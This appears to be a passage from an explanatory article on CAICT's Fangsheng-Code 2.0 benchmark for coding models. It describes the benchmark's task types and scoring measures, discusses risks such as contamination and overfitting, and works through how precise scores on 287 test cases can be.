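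Researchers had similar doubts about coding tests before 2026. Feng, Liu and colleagues wrote in *ComplexCodeEval* (2024) that existing benchmarks help people compare coding models but may not reflect how the models really perform.

### Fangsheng-Code 2.0

CAICT released its upgraded coding benchmark on 11 September 2026 at the China International Fair for Trade in Services in Beijing. 中华网's report on the event, *2026年服贸会“智能原生软件变革与创新交流活动”顺利举办* (2026), lists Fudan, Tianjin, Beihang and Northeastern universities as partners, along with unnamed companies. It confirms the launch and the main speakers but does not describe the benchmark's design. The details below come from ITBear, a technology news site that cites only "the internet" as its source, so they are less certain than figures from CAICT would be.

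At the launch, Cao Feng, who heads the platform and engineering department at CAICT's AI institute, said that existing coding tests use tasks remote from real development, rely on data of uneven quality, and measure too few things. Peng Xin, a professor and vice-dean at Fudan, added that most such tests are more like contests of ability than tests of whether a model can do a developer's job. According to ITBear, some models therefore rank highly but struggle with a company's large and complicated codebase.

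If an online shop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer changes address, a model doing the real job has to find the faulty code among thousands of files and repair it without breaking refunds. A contest question might instead ask for a short function that adds up an order. A model could write that function perfectly and still fail at the repair.

The new benchmark has more than 5,000 items from real projects, covering four kinds of task:

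- **Code generation:** writing new code to meet a request.
- **Defect repair:** finding and fixing a fault.
- **Unit testing:** writing small programs that check whether one part of the software works.
- **Technical documents:** extracting the information that a developer needs from documentation.

The team also sorted 287 selected test cases into basic, advanced and expert levels. ITBear does not make clear how the 287 cases relate to the 5,000 items, or whether a model's score depends on both. It calls the difficulty grading "dynamic", which may mean that cases can move between levels as models improve. That would make expert-level scores from different years hard to compare.

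CAICT scores the models on five kinds of measure, and ITBear describes three of them: basic code quality, engineering value, and efficiency and cost. Engineering value covers whether the code follows a company's rules, whether other developers can maintain it, and whether it passes static scanning, an automated check for faults that doesn't run the code. Efficiency and cost include how much code a model produces in a given time and the resources it uses.

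Cao said the emphasis had moved from whether a model can generate code to whether it can reliably complete complex engineering work. Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, if the steps are independent and it cannot correct itself.

### Which weaknesses remain

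The design is a good answer to the complaint that tests are too far from real use. Items from real projects should be more useful to a software company than general exam questions, and the extra measures could identify models that write working but unmaintainable code. Testers can often check code by running it, which partly avoids the problem of biased judges. Maintainability is more a matter of opinion, and ITBear does not report who or what judges it.

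Contamination is still a serious risk. If the items come from public projects, models may have been trained on the code, and perhaps on the repair, since public projects usually keep a record of every change. If they come from private projects, the companies that supplied them may have an advantage. CAICT could reduce both risks by using only recent changes and leaving out a company's own items when it scores that company's model. ITBear does not report whether CAICT does either.

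Companies may also use the benchmark during development. According to 中华网, Huawei's Fan Na described at the launch how the company uses the Fangsheng system to check the quality of its coding agents. This suggests that engineers find the system useful. But if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same cases that CAICT later uses to rank it, the final score will overstate the model's ability.

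Some of the new measures could create problems. A model that repairs a fault in five lines has usually done a better job than one that needs fifty, but the second has produced more code per minute. Cost is also hard to interpret without the success rate. A model that costs 1 yuan per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 2 yuan per success, as does one that costs 1.8 yuan per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten. A company would still prefer the second, because developers would waste less time on failures. ITBear does not report how CAICT weights the five measures.

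Cao also presented test results at the launch, but neither 中华网 nor ITBear gives any scores or names any of the models tested. They also report no results from the first version of the benchmark, so their coverage doesn't show whether the more realistic tasks changed the models' ranking.

The coding awards that 中华网 does report from the event are graded certifications. JD.com, the aviation technology company TravelSky and a State Grid software subsidiary in Shandong passed CAICT's evaluations of coding tools and development agents, all at level 4+. Every other award for which 中华网 gives a level, including those for office software, is also a 4+, so the levels do not help a customer choose between these products.

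### How precise is a score on 287 cases?

When CAICT's coding scores do become available, small differences between models may mean very little. As an illustration, suppose that all 287 cases count equally, that each is scored pass or fail, and that a model passes 70 per cent of them, or about 201. Its score depends partly on which cases the testers happened to choose. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

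√(0.7 × 0.3 / 287) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±5.3 points, so the model's true pass rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be between 65 and 75 per cent.

A comparison between two such models is even less precise, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √2 times that for a single score, or about 7.5 points. A model that scores 70 per cent may therefore be no better than one that scores 66 per cent.

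But both models take the same cases, so their errors are not really independent. If the testers happen to choose unusually hard cases, both scores will probably fall. Testers can remove much of this shared luck by comparing the models case by case. The cases that both pass or both fail do not help to separate them, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
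|---|---|---|
| **Model A passes** | 185 | 16 |
| **Model A fails** | 4 | 82 |

Model A is probably better than Model B. It passes 201 cases and Model B passes 189, a difference of 4.2 points, which is well inside the 7.5-point margin. But their results differ on only 20 cases, and A passes 16 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.2 per cent of the time.

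The same totals could also come from 100 disagreements, with A winning 56 and B winning 44. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time, so this split is weak evidence that A is better. A reader who sees only the overall scores cannot tell which of the two examples applies.

The real uncertainty may be larger than these figures. If many cases come from the same software project, a model that does well on that project may pass most of them, so 287 cases would provide less information than 287 unrelated ones. Scores for a single difficulty level are also less precise. With three equal levels of about 96 cases each, the margin around a 70 per cent score would be about ±9 points. If CAICT scored each model on 5,000 unrelated items, the margin would be about ±1.3 points.

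CAICT could allow the case-by-case comparison without revealing its questions by numbering the cases and publishing which ones each model passed.
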